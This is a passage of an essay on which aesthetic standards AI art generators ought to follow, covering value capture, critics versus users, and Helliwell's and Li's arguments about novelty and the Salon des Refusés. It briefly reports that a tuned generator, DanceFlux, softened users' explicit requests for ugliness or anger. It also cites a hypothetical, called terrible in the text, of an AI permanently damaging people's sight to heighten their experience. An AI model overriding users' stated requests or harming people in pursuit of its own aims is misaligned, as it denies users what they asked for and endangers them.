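Relying on any score also risks what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Guo and colleagues summarise Nguyen's account and apply it to aesthetic rewards. Value capture begins when people with rich, subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. The number is clear and easy to compare, so it comes to dominate their reasoning. Someone takes up walking for health and pleasure, buys a step counter, and ends up pacing the hallway at night to reach 10,000 steps. The walker's goal is now the step count, and the walker has let the counter's designers decide what makes a good walk.

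Guo and colleagues see two harms in aesthetic tuning. The aim shifts from beautiful pictures to high-scoring ones, and a single reward model determines choices that belong to users. They also describe "reversed alignment", in which users who keep receiving the majority's style gradually adjust their taste to it.

The comparison fits people better than generators, because a generator had no richer idea of beauty to lose when it was trained on a crude score. An engineer who set out to make beautiful pictures and now wants a higher number on a leaderboard has been captured. So has a songwriter who writes for a streaming service's ranking system, a habit Arielli thinks will spread as machines judge more work. Christoph Schuhmann resisted capture by choosing LAION's predictor partly by eye, but this put more of his own taste into the scores, so avoiding capture doesn't make a standard any more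 representative.

Value capture also gives no reason to prefer one group's standard over another's. A score from expert Nanyin performers could draw a developer's attention away from the music, just as a crowd's score can.

### Critics, users and traditions

Hume gives a good reason to follow critics even in a product for the general public. He says many people have only a faint sense of what is good in a work but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. On this view, critics find pleasures that other people would share with a little help. But a generator that copied critics' choices without pointing out what is good in them would often produce work its users disliked. The lay reader who found David Foster Wallace's sentences unbearably long wouldn't have enjoyed them more just because an expert approved. Critics' standards are more useful when a user wants to learn an art or asks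 for criticism of a draft.

Following the user respects the person who has to live with the result, but Arielli points out that people use prompts in two ways. Some describe a definite picture they have in mind. Others offer an idea and leave the picture to the generator, as someone commissioning a house relies on the architect. A developer can follow the first kind of user closely. The second kind has no settled preference yet, so the generator's suggestion will help form one, and "follow the user" gives little guidance about what to suggest. Arielli also worries that thoroughly personalised art would trap people in aesthetic echo chambers and leave them with fewer works in common to talk about.

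When a prompt names a tradition, a generator has a strong reason to follow that tradition's rules on anything the prompt leaves out. Hume thought a critic should judge a speech from the position of its intended audience and any work by how well it achieves its purpose. Someone who asks for a poem in Tang regulated verse is therefore also asking for its tone rules, even without listing them. This doesn't help when the prompt names no tradition or when the user wants to break the rules deliberately.

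These positions conflict less if different products can follow different standards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of with the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole. Applied to art, this would let a music tutor follow the standards of teachers in its tradition while a party-invitation maker followed popular taste. Choosing a standard for a general-purpose generator is harder because it fills many roles, sometimes for the same user.

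### Should a generator make what people don't yet like?

All the standards so far depend on someone's existing taste, which the philosopher Alice Helliwell considers a limitation. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), she argues that aesthetic values are among the human values AI could fail to share, and that people shouldn't want it to share them fully. She supports Martin Peterson's "moderate" thesis that AI should align with some human values but not all.

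Helliwell explains her reasoning in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*. She argues that people are unreliable judges of what is good for them, as their first reactions to new art clearly show. If a system always gave them what they thought they wanted, they would lose the chance of another Van Gogh. The hosts ask whether later admirers of such art merely uncover values they already had, in which case a fully aligned system would have served those values too. Helliwell answers that a system couldn't learn values that people don't know they hold. Her answer is convincing for systems trained on votes, but it implies that the problem is missing evidence. If developers could find out what people would come to admire, full alignment would look much less harmful.

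Helliwell's example of a possible new aesthetic quality is the weirdness of early AI images, with their extra fingers and misplaced features, which some artists sought out. Developers now train this quality away with detectors for malformed anatomy. Helliwell also argues that the freedom to depart from human values can't extend to safety. She imagines an AI system that admires restaurants that serve dinner in the dark and decides to heighten people's experience by permanently damaging their sight. The idea might be creative, but acting on it would be terrible.

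Misalignment alone doesn't produce new art, though. In another of Helliwell's examples, a system infers from people's love of landscapes that they love green. It departs from human taste, but would probably just produce a lot of green pictures.

### The Salon and the works it refused

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a short workshop paper (Li, 2026), makes a historical version of the argument. The Salon was the official Paris exhibition, whose jury refused so many works in 1863 that the government allowed a separate show for them, the Salon des Refusés. Li argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. The model would have predicted contemporary opinion correctly but missed the painting's importance. Under what Li calls the Salon Effect, tuning suppresses initial rejection, which Li says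 has been a "necessary condition" for new movements.

The Salon jury refused Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* in 1863, but despite its conventional taste, the Salon showed his *Olympia* in 1865, where critics and visitors mocked it. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* concedes that patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance, and limits its claim to movements that overturned an entrenched taste, such as Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus. That makes the claim true almost by definition, since a taste that welcomed a movement at once would hardly count as entrenched against it. The Bauhaus is also an odd example, because it opened in 1919 as a state-funded school.

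Even if every great movement began with rejection, most rejected work would still be forgettable. Suppose artists submit 1,000 paintings, of which later generations will admire 10. If the jury refuses 9 of those 10 and 60% of the other 990, later generations will admire only 9 of the 603 rejected paintings.

| | Paintings | Later admired | Share later admired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 603 | 9 | 1.5% |
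| Accepted | 397 | 1 | 0.25% |

In this example, a refused painting is about six times as likely as an accepted one to be admired later, but more than 98% of the refused paintings never are. If the jury were less hostile to new work, that advantage would shrink or disappear. A developer who rewarded a generator for low scores would mostly get images with smeared skies and malformed hands.

Li argues that styles arise as coherent answers to particular materials, technologies and ideas, so a model that has learned only from finished pictures can copy the surface of a style without the reasoning behind it. Li wants the human to supply a constraint and the generator to work within it. For example, an artist might ask for a two-ink poster that is readable from a passing tram. This is a plausible way to get a generator past its default style, but Li's claim that the solution "isn't better reward"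 goes too far. DanceFlux, the generator tuned on general appeal, often softened explicit requests for ugliness or anger, and it might do the same to an awkward constraint.

How much novelty is useful may depend on how good the existing work is. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose images and altered them over many rounds. Images made without popularity information seemed to improve faster at first and then fall behind. The paper explains this with a model in which each image is a string of N digits, all 0 or 1, and its quality is the number of 1s. If a share q of the digits are already 1s, changing one digit at random alters the quality on average by:

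(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

A random change adds 0.6 correct digits on average when only 20% of the digits are right, but subtracts 0.8 when 90% are right. People who could see what was popular made smaller changes, which slowed early progress but may have protected good images later.

By this reasoning, a generator should experiment more in a new medium than in a mature one. But in the model, the best image is fixed from the start and everyone would recognise an improvement, whereas in Li's examples the idea of a good picture changed along with the pictures. A developer who wants to leave room for such changes can't score them in advance. It is safer to keep unusual styles in the training data, even if today's raters dislike them, so that they stay available and artists and audiences can decide over time which ones are worth developing.
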